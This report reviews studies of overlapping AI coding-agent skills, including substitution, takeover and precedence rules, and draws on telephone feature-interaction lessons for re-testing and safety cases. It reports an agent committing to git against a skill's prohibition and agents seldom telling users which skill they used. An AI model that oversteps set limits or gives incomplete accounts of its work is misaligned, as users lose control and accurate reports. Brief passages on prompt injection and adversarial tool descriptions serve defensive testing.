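Yan and colleagues measured overlap between AI skills in October 2026, in what they believe is the first study of its kind. They first worked out which skills Claude Code would load in each project in 20,947 public repositories. To find overlapping skills without reading every skill in full, they compared only names and descriptions, which left 822,109 candidate pairs. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then read a sample of 3,754 pairs and judged that the two skills did the same job in 1,639 of them. In a trial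 on 615 pairs, the researchers set the cut-off for the name-and-description filter so that it missed at most 5% of the pairs GPT-6 Astra confirmed. Calder and colleagues' review gave no miss rates for the telephone filters.

An estimated 23.5% of installed skills already share a project with another skill for the same job. One project, for example, has a skill for Word documents from Anthropic's collection and another from OpenAI's. The share is 37% in projects that have copied a whole collection and 19% in other projects. The true figures are probably higher, because the judge looked only at each skill's closest match and the data leave out most personal skills.

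### Scoring what a skill adds

Yan and colleagues tested 312 of the pairs. Checking only whether the agent finished the task would have told them little, since both skills in a pair exist to get the same task done. They therefore listed each skill's "core functions", the requirements that meet three conditions:

- A competent model would usually not meet the requirement without the skill.
- The requirement appears word for word in the skill.
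- Someone can check it in the agent's output.

The researchers fixed these lists before any run. A run's fidelity is the share of the installed skill's core functions that the agent fulfils, counting only the first three that apply to the task. If the agent fulfils two of three, fidelity is 67%. They also marked a core function as exclusive if the other skill in the pair doesn't require it. In the tested pairs, 73% of core functions were exclusive.

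Each pair of skills had one request, which described the job without naming a skill. Claude Code worked on the request with three models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5) and four sets of available skills: the installed skill alone, the similar skill alone, both, or the installed skill and an unrelated one. Other runs changed the order or location of the skills or tested a remedy. In total, there were 6,368 runs, which took 542 hours of agent time.

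A second, similar skill can do harm in two ways. In substitution, the agent uses it instead of the installed skill. In interference, the agent uses the installed skill, but the result still changes, perhaps because the agent has also read the similar skill's instructions. The agent may also use neither skill.

### A commit that one skill forbids

One project has a skill called "checkpoint", which forbids any change to the state of git, the program that records the versions of a project's files. Yan and colleagues gave Haiku 4.5 the same request twice:

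1. With only "checkpoint" installed, the model saved a handoff note and committed nothing, so the project's recorded history stayed as it was.
2. The researchers then added a similar skill of the same name in a folder called "checkpoint-2". This time the model used the new skill and committed the work. Its reply didn't mention which skill it had used.

Both runs completed the task. In the telephone engineers' formal test, the first skill's property would be "the agent never changes the state of git", which the skill satisfies on its own but the combination violates. Both skills satisfy the property "the agent completes the task", so testing for completion can't reveal the conflict. A team that wanted only people to commit work might discover the violation only by reading the project's history.

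### What the second skill takes away

Adding a similar skill reduced the share of runs that used the installed skill by 19.9 percentage points. An unrelated skill reduced it by 5.9 points. Most of the difference is therefore due to the overlap and not to having one more skill in the list. The shares of runs were as follows:

| Skills available | Used the installed skill | Used only the other skill | Used neither |
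|---|---|---|---|
| Installed skill alone | 69.7% | – | 30.3% |
| With an unrelated skill | 63.9% | 0.1% | 36.0% |
| With a similar skill | 49.9% | 12.1% | 38.0% |

Yan and colleagues sum this up by saying that a similar skill takes one in five runs away from the installed skill. The installed skill did lose 19.9 percentage points, but the similar skill gained only 12.1 of them. In most of the other lost runs, the agent opened no skill at all.

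Task completion rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. Fidelity fell by 2.6 points overall and by 5.6 points on core functions exclusive to one skill, but was unaffected on core functions shared by both skills.

A loss of 2.6 points looks small when a fifth of the runs were affected, partly because agents did almost as well with the similar skill. They fulfilled 57.3% of the core functions with the installed skill alone and 46.3% with only the similar one, so replacing the skill in every run would have lowered that rate by only about 11 points. The models may fulfill some core functions without any skill, but the study included no such runs, so it doesn't show how many.

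The loss was also uneven across the runs. Runs with a substitution lost 8.0 points of fidelity and accounted for 36% of the total loss. Runs that used neither skill accounted for 45%, and runs that used the installed skill accounted for 20%.

Users would rarely have noticed the substitution. In its final reply, the agent named the skill it had used in only one of the 113 substituted runs (0.9%), and it never mentioned that another skill also fitted the request.

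### Which skill wins

When a personal skill and a project skill have the same name, the application may choose between them before the model sees either. Yan and colleagues found that the main coding agents follow different rules:

| Coding agent | Personal and project skills with the same name |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | The personal skill wins |
| Gemini CLI | The project skill wins |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | The project skill wins |
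| Codex | The model gets both and chooses |

The implementation guide for the skill format calls the project-first rule the universal convention, but two of these four agents don't follow it. A team can put one skill in its repository and get different behaviour depending on which agent each developer uses. Yan and colleagues cite a public bug report from a developer who asked for a project's self-improvement skill and got a personal copy with the same name. The copy targeted the wrong repository, which the developer noticed only from the output.

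Claude Code has more levels than these two. According to Anthropic, a company-wide skill overrides a personal one, a personal skill overrides a project one, and any of them overrides a skill that comes with the program. Plugin skills have the plugin's name as a prefix, so their names never clash with those of other skills. Skills in subfolders keep their names, so a repository can have one "deploy" skill at the top and another in the folder for its website. Claude Code lists both and relies on the model to follow an instruction to use the one whose folder contains the files it is working on.

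A skill's name can also affect when it runs. Since version 2.1.286, Claude Code has had built-in instructions for the model to run any personal or project skill called "verify" before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. Anthropic intends this for skills that check code, but the instructions would presumably also apply to a skill of that name that checks invoices.

Yan and colleagues measured the effect of location using 81 pairs of skills with the same name. When the similar skill was in the developer's personal folder, it removed the project's skill from the list in every run, as the rule requires, and use of the project's skill fell by 35.0 points. But in 29.2% of the runs, the model still found and read the project skill's files. When the similar skill came from a plugin, agents used it in only 2.9% of runs, and use of the project's skill fell by 6.2 points, about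 the same drop as an unrelated skill caused in the full set of pairs.

Reversing the order of the list changed use of the installed skill by only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. The reversal required adding a character to the front of the similar skill's name, and that change alone seems to have had a larger effect, of 4.4 points.

### Blocking the similar skill

The agent's results depended on which skill it opened first. In 79 cases, the same model working on the same pair of skills opened one first in one run and the other first in another. When it opened the similar skill first, the share of the installed skill's exclusive core functions that it fulfilled was 9.4 points lower. The drop was 22.1 points with Haiku 4.5 and zero with Opus 5, which often read both skills. Agents that opened the similar skill first did so before changing any file 97% of the time.

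Yan and colleagues therefore placed a guard at that moment. It is a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before a tool call, and it works like this:

1. The agent tries to open the similar skill before it has read the installed one.
2. The hook refuses the call and tells the model to use the installed skill, without mentioning any of its rules.
3. Once the agent is using the installed skill, the hook continues to refuse the similar one.

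The researchers reran 187 pair-and-model combinations in which the agent had earlier opened the similar skill first. After a refusal, the model switched to the installed skill 96% of the time. Across all runs, the hook raised fidelity on the exclusive core functions by 9.1 points, but task completion didn't clearly change. Because the researchers assigned the hook at random, these reruns are stronger evidence about the first read than the comparison of the 79 cases.

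The guard is a precedence rule that ordinary code enforces, so someone has to decide which skill takes priority. The researchers suggest that a platform could record this decision once for each pair. But blocking the similar skill also discards any useful rules it contains. The guard also acts only when an agent tries to open the similar skill, so it doesn't help when the agent opens neither. Those runs accounted for the largest part of the lost fidelity.

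These tests used only Claude Code, because the full set of runs cost about $5,550. The researchers also ran 193 pairs on Codex with three OpenAI models. Use of the installed skill fell by 18.2 points, compared with 20.1 for the same pairs on Claude Code, and task completion again stayed about the same. The main effect therefore occurs in more than one company's agent, but the researchers don't report testing the guard or the location rules on Codex.

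The Claude Code tests also differed from normal use because the researchers raised the limit on the total length of the skill list so that the models could compare the descriptions. Under the usual limit, at least one of the two descriptions would have been missing for Opus 5 in 95.8% of the lists that contained both skills. Models may therefore choose differently for developers who keep the usual limit.

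### When the model has both files

*One Skill Takes Over* (Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad, 2026) studied what happens once a model has both skills in its context window. It also scored both skills, whereas Yan and colleagues scored only the one installed first.

Their benchmark, SKILLCLASH, has 16 pairs of skills for jobs such as writing a bug report or a database query. Each skill has six rules, which a program can check, and one worked example of a finished output. The researchers wrote the skills themselves in order to control how the rules relate. Their pair for commit messages, the short notes that describe a change to a project, looks like this:

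| Kind of rule | First skill | Second skill |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | The first line starts with "feat:" or "fix:" | The first line starts with the ticket number |
| Shared | A line records whether the change has passed testing | The same |
| Entangled (compatible only with care) | The last line is a sign-off | The message ends with a reference to the ticket |
| Exclusive | Lines for the reason, the risk and any breaking change | A bulleted list, and lines for the component and for undoing the change |

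The two skills have 12 rules between them. One rule appears in both skills and two rules contradict each other, so an output can follow at most ten distinct rules. For each run, the researchers chose one skill as the primary and counted its side of the contradiction as correct. An output that follows only the primary skill scores six out of ten, or 60%.

The tests covered five small open models and two larger ones, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1. Every model was instructed to follow all the rules of both skills. With one skill loaded, the models followed 93 to 99% of its rules. With both loaded, they followed 61 to 62% of each skill's rules on average. Loading an unrelated skill made no difference, so the extra length was not the cause. The larger models did no better than the smallest.

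The contradiction explains little of the drop, because an output can still satisfy 11 of the 12 rules, or 92%. An output that follows all of one skill but only the shared rule of the other satisfies 7 of 12, or 58%, which is close to what the researchers measured. Depending on the model, 45 to 78% of outputs roughly fit this pattern, following all three rules exclusive to one skill and none of the three exclusive to the other. Razmara and colleagues call this takeover. Asked for a commit message, one small model followed all six rules of the ticket skill but left out the lines for reason, risk and breaking changes, although nothing in the ticket skill conflicts with them.

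### Why the examples matter

The main cause of takeover was the worked example in each skill. Each example followed only one skill's rules, and the models copied its format. When the researchers removed both examples, takeover fell to between 7 and 41% on the six models they tested this way. When they kept only one example, the skill that had it accounted for 67 to 93% of takeovers on five of six models. When they moved that example to the other skill, the other skill accounted for most takeovers instead. When they ended both files with a shared example that followed both skills' rules, takeover fell to between 1 and 15%.

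The order of the two files also often determined which skill won. The skill listed first won 77% of the takeovers with GPT-4.1 but only 3% with a small model called Phi-4-mini. This is compatible with the Claude Code result, where order hardly mattered, because that result concerned the order of short descriptions from which the model chose a skill, while this one concerns the order of two complete files that the model already has.

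For database queries, takeover occurred in at most 19% of any model's outputs, because the two sets of rules governed different parts of the query and the models could blend them.

### Telling the model or merging the files

Razmara and colleagues tried many remedies. Some add an instruction without changing the skills, while others edit the skill files. The table gives the share of the ten achievable rules that the models followed, and how often the two larger models followed all ten.

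| Remedy | Rules followed, small models | Rules followed, larger models | All ten followed, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58–60% | 59–60% | 1% |
| State which skill has priority | 62–65% | 63–71% | 0–9% |
| Write with one skill, then revise with the other | 53–63% | 60–67% | 0% |
| List the rules before answering | 62–74% | 63–71% | 1–14% |
| Tell the model to apply both skills | 69–78% | 88–89% | 21–22% |
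| Copy all the rules into one file, without examples | 66–79% | 86–90% | 19–30% |
| Keep two files, each ending with an example that follows both | 91–94% | 90–96% | 60–76% |
| Let the model merge the files itself | 71–87% | 94–95% | 51–57% |
| Use a file merged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 96–99% | 99% | 91–94% |

The priority instruction barely helped because it only determines which of two contradictory rules should win, and most of the missing rules contradicted no other rule. It also left both examples in place, and one skill still took over in 36 to 82% of outputs. Telling the larger models to apply both skills stopped either one from taking over, but only about a third of their outputs kept both of the rules that interact.

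A merged file gives the model one set of rules and one example. Removing the example from Claude Opus 5.5's files lowered the share of outputs that followed all ten rules by 14 to 52 percentage points. A correct example added 12 to 17 points to the share of rules followed, while an incorrect one added little or nothing. The choice of merging model therefore matters. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an example that satisfied every achievable rule in 30 of its 32 files, while Mistral-7B did so in none.

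Merging the skills more methodically didn't make up for a weak model. The model had to list the rules, label the pairs that interact, combine the entangled ones and copy the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all 48 interacting pairs correctly, while the other seven models got between 2 and 39 right. Some of the labels are hard for people too. A co-author who had not seen the answers found every contradictory and shared pair but correctly labelled only 8 of the 16 entangled ones.

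The researchers tried two further methods on small models. In the first, a model repeatedly tested the combined rule list on practice requests and rewrote it to fix the failures, which raised its score from 79% to 92%. This method needs a program or another model to check every rule, and real skills come without such checks. In the second, the researchers altered the model's internal activity as it ran, pushing it towards the skill that had lost. That skill then won in 38 to 49% of takeovers, but the model followed both skills in at most 13%.

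The best-supported remedy here for a developer with two overlapping skills is to merge them once with a strong model. Someone still has to notice the overlap, decide which instruction to keep where the skills contradict each other, and redo the merge when either author updates a skill. To help with the first step, Anthropic offers a command that has Claude check a user's skills and other instructions for conflicts, but neither study tested it.

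### Real skills and newer models

Takeover is probably less common in practice than in SKILLCLASH. The benchmark's skills have short, rigid format rules, and each skill comes with an example that leaves out the other skill's rules. Razmara and colleagues looked for the same effect in Yan and colleagues' public data on real skills. When agents had used both skills, the share of the installed skill's exclusive requirements they met was about 8 percentage points lower than when they had only that skill. This gap is much smaller than the one in the benchmark, and something else about those runs could explain it, because the agents chose which skills to open.

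Both papers are preprints, and newer models have overtaken the ones they tested. Opus 5.5 has succeeded Opus 5, the strongest model in the Claude Code tests. Razmara and colleagues used Opus 5.5 to merge files but did not test how well it follows them. Substitution may be less of a problem for better models, since Opus 5 lost nothing by opening the wrong skill first. The benchmark shows no sign that larger models handle takeover better unless someone adds an instruction or changes the files.

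No other team appears to have published a replication of either study. The closest is *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), a study plan with no results yet. The researchers plan 20,400 runs of Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. In 960 of these runs, they will replace unrelated skills with near-duplicates and record which ones the agent opens.

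The planned test with three near-duplicate skills could confirm or weaken the finding on substitution, but only if the effect is large. Lee and colleagues plan ten runs for each condition, so a single comparison will count as significant only if the two rates differ by at least 40 points, twice the drop on Claude Code. Three near-duplicates may draw away more runs than one did, however. The plan does not test takeover, because it records whether an agent opens a skill but not whether the agent then follows the skill's rules.

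## Which telephone lessons apply when a tool is added to an AI system

Suppose a company has tested an AI system with fifteen tools and wants to add one more. The supplier has tested the new tool and found no faults, and the company's tests of the old system found none either. Telephone engineers were in this position whenever they added a feature. Their experience supports an argument for testing again:

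1. Different people build the parts separately, and the parts act on something they share. In an exchange, that was a call, a line or a keypad. In an AI system, it is the context window, the user's data and any accounts the tools can change.
2. Tests of each part alone, or of the old combination, don't cover the new combination.
3. Adding a part therefore reopens the earlier assurance. The company has to check whether its old results still hold before it relies on them for the new system.

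Adding a tool means the system's earlier assurance has to be checked again, even though every old result may still be true. This follows from the formal test alone, in which a guarantee covers only one particular combination of features. Telephony adds evidence that this limit matters in practice, since engineers kept finding conflicts between features that worked on their own, but nobody published how often subscribers ran into them.

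Calder and colleagues mention that the feature interaction problem also occurs in computer-aided design and in planning manufacturing processes. People in the telecommunications industry now draw the comparison with AI. In *Q&A*, Saunders interviews Joe Cumello of Blue Planet, a network automation company, who says that networks often fail because millions of working components interact in unexpected ways. Cumello gives no figures, and his company sells software for managing such networks. He is also discussing large numbers of agents on shared infrastructure rather than several tools in one agent.

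In one respect, the argument is stronger for AI tools than for telephone features. Call Waiting has no effect on a call unless someone else rings the busy line, but a tool's description can affect a task even if the system never uses the tool. In Yan and colleagues' tests, for example, the unrelated skills slightly reduced use of the installed skill.

### A known problem in a harder form

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) applies the telephone engineers' idea to systems that combine several machine-learned models. Its main example is an image-captioning program that Nushi and colleagues studied in 2017. The program uses three models in sequence. The first lists the objects in the picture, with a confidence score for each. The second writes 500 plausible sentences from this list. The third compares the sentences with the picture and picks one.

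The program captioned one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The first model detected a blender that wasn't there, although with low confidence. The second turned the words into an odd sentence, and the third chose that sentence despite the low score. All three contributed to the mistake, so it is hard to tell which one a programmer should fix.

Fixing a fault in one component may not improve the system's output. The program described another picture as a teddy bear sitting on a computer, although there was no computer. When the researchers corrected the list of objects by hand, the caption got worse. It now included a person, probably because the second model rated glasses as more likely on a person than on a bear. A company that fixes a bug in one tool of an AI system therefore has reason to re-test the others, because the rest of the system may have been compensating for the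 bug.

Kästner and colleagues trace both problems to missing specifications. They contrast the caption program with tax software, where every amount is either right or wrong and correcting one part should never make the whole less correct, but they note that most ordinary software has weak specifications or none. In one example, a WordPress plugin replaces the code "[:weather:]" in a blog post with a forecast, and another replaces ":]" with a smiling face. Each plugin does what its author intended, but if the second runs first, it changes the end of the weather code and the first no longer recognises it.

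Kästner and colleagues conclude that machine learning may push engineers further but that the problems "are not fundamentally new". They argue from examples and don't measure how much harder the problem has become. The caption program differs from an agent because one team chose its three models and fixed their order. The WordPress plugins are a closer match because strangers wrote them and a site's owner put them together. Kästner and colleagues say most such plugins work well together, which is a reason not to expect every new tool to cause trouble.

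### Tools without exact specifications

The formal test needs an exact property for each part, such as "no call from Alice's line ever connects to Carol". Many AI tools and skills have no property that exact. Kästner and colleagues note that engineers use machine learning because nobody can write down the rule for a right answer, and that they judge a model by how often it is right. When Yan and colleagues tested skills one at a time, the skills met little more than half of their main requirements, so many skills would fail a strict test before anyone added a second one.

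Telephone engineers often lacked specifications too, and had to reconstruct them from working systems. Some properties of AI skills, such as "The agent never changes the state of git", are as exact as any in the telephone benchmark. Yan and colleagues extracted 26,198 checkable requirements from 3,115 skills, about eight per skill.

These requirements are harder to check than to list. Ordinary scripts could check 327 of the 921 main requirements in the tested pairs, but the other 594 needed an AI judge. On a sample of its verdicts, the judge's agreement with two human raters was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is slightly below the 0.8 that the researchers treat as the threshold for firm conclusions.

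A company can therefore keep the strict test for prohibitions and use a comparison for everything else:

r(p1 | F1 + F2) ≥ r(p1 | F1) − m

Here r is the share of runs in which the property holds, and m is the largest drop the company would accept. If a skill follows the house style in 80% of runs on its own and m is 5 percentage points, it must still do so in at least 75% of runs alongside the new tool.

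Kästner and colleagues suggest that each part come with a test that passes regardless of what else is installed. The weather plugin's test would fail as soon as someone switched on the smiley plugin. An AI system with sixteen tools would need sixteen sets of tests, all run on the complete system, which is far fewer than one set for each pair of tools. Such tests would have caught the forbidden git commit, because an ordinary request for the first skill was enough to trigger it. They would probably miss the shop's leak of Dave's address, because no connector's supplier would have written a test for a rule that belongs to the whole shop, so the company has to write tests for such rules itself.

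### A model that may choose differently next time

A telephone exchange behaves the same way under the same conditions, but an agent may choose a different tool on the next run. One clean test run is therefore weak evidence that the tools don't interfere with each other, and one successful run after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked.

This difference is smaller than it looks. Some telephone interactions depended on chance as well, such as the two copies of Call ASAP that collided only if they ran at about the same moment. Agents are also fairly consistent. Yan and colleagues repeated 512 of their test cases two or three times, and in 88.9% of comparisons the runs agreed on whether the agent used the installed skill. A skill that the model used in 94% of runs would give about the same agreement, because two runs match if both use it or neither does:

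0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89

Yan and colleagues decided that one run per case was enough, which is reasonable for an average over 312 pairs of skills. A company that cares about one particular pair can't rely on such an average, so it needs to run that pair many times and should report a failure rate with a margin of error instead of "passed".

Important decisions should also move from the model into ordinary code, which gives the same result each time. The guard that refused the similar skill worked this way, as do information-flow labels. A fixed order of precedence also works if someone can say which tool should take priority. The model's response to such a rule may still vary, since the agent didn't always switch skills after the guard's refusal.

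### Outsiders who want a conflict

A few people had reasons to cause feature interactions on purpose, such as a child who could get around call barring by phoning a friend who had forwarded calls to the barred number. But they needed control of a telephone line, whereas an outsider using prompt injection only has to get the agent to read some text.

In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) compares this with delegating work to a colleague. Manipulating a colleague takes deception, which organisations recognise as an attack and train their staff to resist. Dykstra thinks an agent's inputs are easier for attackers to reach and less familiar to defenders.

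Suppliers can also influence which tools an agent chooses through the tools' descriptions. Yan and colleagues cite a study by Faghih and colleagues in which editing a tool's description could make agents use it more than ten times as much. They also cite Saha and colleagues' finding that agents prefer a copy of a skill that has an adversarial description. A supplier could therefore change which tool an agent chooses when tools conflict, without changing any code.

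Hostile outsiders, if anything, strengthen the argument for re-testing. An attacker could exploit the shop's leak only because the agent had three particular connectors together, and studying combinations is the natural way to find such a set.

Failure rates from ordinary tests predict future failures only if future requests resemble the test requests. If the agent mishandles one message in a thousand, a few hundred ordinary messages will probably not reveal the fault, but an attacker can search for the message that triggers it and then send that message every day. Dykstra makes the more general point that defenders are uncertain about the whole system, while attackers only have to understand one path through it.

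A filter for AI tools should always keep for testing any combination that connects text from outsiders, private data and a way to send data out, even if the tools' descriptions have nothing in common. Someone should then test that combination by attacking it. If the data are sensitive, a good score in those tests is not enough, and the company should also enforce the rule in code or leave out one of the tools.

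### Actions that are hard to undo

Ending the call was a tolerable way to resolve a rare telephone conflict because losing a call does little harm. An agent may already have sent an email or paid an invoice by the time someone notices a conflict. Marples and Magill's feature manager could try out an outcome and then undo it, but an application can't take back an email that has reached another company's server. Dykstra's examples include an agent that changes firewall rules and an AI-assisted update to an insulin delivery system.

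Telephone mistakes could be irreversible too. Nobody can undo a conversation between Alice and a person she had barred, and a dropped call to 911 could do more harm than most mistakes in office work. But much of what agents do is easy to reverse. Git keeps earlier versions of a file, and a user can delete a draft. The coding agent in another of Dykstra's examples only proposes a change, and a human reviewer has to approve it.

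A company should therefore base its testing standard for a tool on the action the tool takes. It might accept weak statistical evidence for a tool that formats drafts. For a tool that sends payments, the number of test runs needed soon becomes impractical, and it makes more sense to require approval, delay the action, or show the user a preview of it. Approval also has limits. Dykstra points out that companies designed their reviews, meetings and audits for human output, and agents can produce work faster than these processes can handle.

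### Will better models settle the conflicts?

One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will notice when two tools conflict and do what the user meant. Checking combinations would then be necessary only until such models exist.

Some of Yan and colleagues' results support the objection. With both skills installed, Haiku 4.5 used neither in 56.4% of runs, while Opus 5 used neither in 15.5% and both in 36.8%. Opus 5 was also more open with users, naming the skill it had used in 21.0% of its final replies, compared with 7.7% for all three models together. Opening the wrong skill first did not seem to hurt Opus 5's performance.

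The randomised guard experiment casts doubt on that last result. In the runs where Opus 5 chose the similar skill first, blocking that skill raised fidelity on the requirements exclusive to the installed skill by 12.8 points, compared with 20.7 points for Haiku 4.5. The similar skill had still lowered Opus 5's fidelity, though probably by less than it lowered Haiku 4.5's.

A capable model can also undermine a rule about which skill takes priority. When a developer's personal skill overrode a project skill of the same name, Opus 5 still read the project skill's files in 53.1% of runs. A developer who had installed the personal version to replace the project's would not want this, though the team that wrote the project skill might.

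A model also cannot reliably infer a preference that nobody has expressed, such as Alice's reason for forwarding her calls. Unlike a telephone exchange, an agent could ask the user. Kästner and colleagues mention that Android does this when several apps can open the same video. No model in Yan and colleagues' tests ended a run by asking the user to choose between the skills, but the runs were non-interactive, so nobody would have answered.

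Developers can remove some conflicts before the agent starts work. The merged file did this for pairs of skills, and *SkillFusion* (2026) takes a similar approach, with different rules for different kinds of interaction between instructions. But a merged skill needs its own tests because it is a new part.

Switching to a better model also requires new tests, because the new model will make every choice between tools and the old tests measured how the old model made those choices. A company may have good reason to expect fewer conflicts after an upgrade, but it can only find out by testing again.

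### A sixteenth tool

In a hypothetical example, a shop's AI agent has fifteen tools, including connectors for order records, incoming mail and outgoing mail. The shop wants to add a sixteenth, which sends text messages to customers.

The new tool forms a pair with each of the 15 old tools. It also forms 105 triples, one with each pair of old tools. If the shop tests each new pair 50 times, it needs 750 runs.

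A filter can reduce this. Suppose it keeps only four pairs:

- Text messages and outgoing mail, because the model might use either to contact a customer.
- Text messages and order records, because a message could contain another customer's data.
- Text messages and incoming mail, because a stranger's email could contain instructions to send one.
- Text messages and a skill for writing delivery notices, because the skill's rules assume that notices go out by email.

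The shop now needs 200 runs. Yan and colleagues' runs cost about 87 cents and took about five minutes each on average, so similar runs would add up as follows:

| Test, with 50 runs each | Combinations | Runs | Approximate cost | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs left by the filter | 4 | 200 | $170 | 17 hours |
| All new pairs | 15 | 750 | $650 | 64 hours |
| All new triples | 105 | 5,250 | $4,600 | 447 hours |
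| All pairs, after a change of model | 120 | 6,000 | $5,200 | 511 hours |

The shop can run many tests at once, so the hours matter less than they seem to. Writing the requests and deciding what counts as a failure may take more work, which the table doesn't include.

The agent should have all sixteen tools during these runs, and each request should give it a reason to use both tools in the pair. Microsoft likewise advises developers to test with the extensions their users have. If the shop installed just two tools at a time, it would be testing a system that none of its staff will use. If a run fails, the shop can then remove tools to find the cause.

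Suppose the 50 runs of one pair produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 50 clean runs is (1 − p)^50. The shop can find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result by setting the chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.058

After 50 clean runs, the pair could still fail in up to about 6% of runs, at 95% confidence. If the agent sends 100 text messages a day, that could mean six failures a day. A pair that fails in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of passing the same test. To lower the limit to 1%, the shop would need about 300 clean runs, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000.

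The other 11 pairs remain untested, and the filter may have wrongly discarded one of them. The shop can check this by testing two of the 11, chosen at random, which would take 100 more runs. A failure in either pair would be a reason to revise the filter.

Filtering by pairs also misses a risk that involves three tools. Order records, incoming mail and text messages together could give a stranger a route to another customer's data. The mail and records connectors were already installed, so the new pairs don't include that combination. The shop should test all three together with hostile messages.

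The shop can check the remaining triples with less testing. Each new triple is an old pair plus the new tool, so the shop can repeat its old tests with the new tool installed. Running the test for each of the 105 old pairs twice takes 210 runs. If none fails, the average failure rate is probably below about 1.4%. This can reveal a general decline early, such as one caused by crowding, but it is weak evidence about any single pair, because a pair that fails half the time has a one in four chance of passing both runs.

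If the shop replaces the model, it must reconsider all 120 pairs, including those it has just tested. Testing them all without a filter takes 6,000 runs, nearly as many as Yan and colleagues' whole study. If the filter again keeps four pairs in fifteen, it leaves 32 pairs, which take 1,600 runs. But the old filter may no longer be right, because the new model may confuse tools that the old one distinguished.

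### What a safety case could claim

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The shop's tests could support the claim that, with a named model and specific versions of the application and tools, any one of the four tested pairs probably fails on fewer than 6% of requests like the test requests, since each pair had no failures in 50 runs. The tests can't support the broader claim that all sixteen tools are safe together.

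The case should also state that most of the 11 discarded pairs and nearly all of the triples are untested, and it has to justify accepting a rate of up to 6%. That rate may be acceptable for messages in the wrong format but not for messages that leak customer data, so the argument about leaks has to rest on the code that blocks them, with tests of that code as the evidence.

Because the claim names versions, a change of version takes the system outside it. The shop therefore needs a record that connects each piece of evidence to the things it depends on:

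| What to record | What should trigger new tests |
|---|---|
| The version of the model | The shop or its provider changes the model, which reopens every pair |
| The version and settings of the application | An update changes which tools the model sees or which one wins a name clash |
| The code, description and permissions of each tool | The supplier changes any of these, even to fix a bug |
| The properties, with the requests used to test them | Staff start using the agent for a new kind of work |
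| The tested combinations, with runs and failures | Someone adds a tool, or a failure occurs in use |
| The discarded pairs, with reasons | A conflict appears in one of them |
| The guards, labels and approvals | Someone loosens one or switches it off |

The record should also name the person who decides what to do when two tools conflict, a question that telephone companies left open.

A connector's descriptions come from the supplier's server, so the supplier can change them without the shop installing an update. The shop can save a copy of each description and have a program compare it with the current text every day. Yan and colleagues had a similar problem with public repositories, whose owners can rewrite or delete files, so they stored an identifier for the exact contents of every file they used.

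Some changes won't trigger anything, because a provider might adjust its model or change how its application ranks tools without telling the shop. Microsoft calls composition a moving target for this reason, and recommends including it in regular evaluations instead of checking it once. Dykstra's proposals similarly include tracking assumptions so that a change can invalidate them, and measuring "invalidation latency", presumably the time between the change and when people stop relying on the old evidence.

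Keeping such a record current is difficult when the system changes constantly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the obstacles, including too much incoming evidence, the complexity of updating an argument automatically, and a lack of common standards and reliable tools. These obstacles are worst for developers of the largest models. A shop with sixteen tools could manage with a spreadsheet and a script, as long as someone is responsible for checking them.

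### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes close to requiring re-evaluation when a tool is added. It covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Before releasing such a model, a provider that has signed the Code writes a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must also list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, much like the list of triggers in the shop's record.

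Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Two of the Code's examples concern tools directly. One is a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through "access to additional tools". The other is a material change in how the model is used or integrated into AI systems.

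A new tool therefore doesn't automatically require an update to the report. A provider may well have to update it after giving its model a tool for running programs on other people's computers, but almost certainly not after adding a weather forecast.

When an update is due, the provider also has to repeat the full risk assessment, though it may reuse parts that are still appropriate. This resembles the shop's selective re-testing. The updated report needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the provider has to finish all this before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable" time after learning of the grounds for the update. The Code doesn't make clear whether adding a new tool around an unchanged model counts as a change to the model, so a provider could argue for the later deadline.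 For its most capable models, the provider generally has to update the report at least every six months anyway.

The Code also requires providers to keep a description of how their model is integrated into AI systems, but only as far as they know. A provider may not know that a shop in another country has connected the model to its customer records.

The Code is voluntary. Providers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the EU law behind it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview also states that the European Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will presume that a provider who follows the Code complies with the law, but the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

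The shop has no duty under this chapter, which applies to providers of models and expressly excludes AI systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with the EU and Californian rules in mind, is also organized around models. Other EU laws may still apply to the shop, for example if it leaks a customer's address. But the Code does not require the shop to run the 200 tests when it adds the sixteenth tool. The model's provider has duties under the Code, but may never learn that the tool exists.
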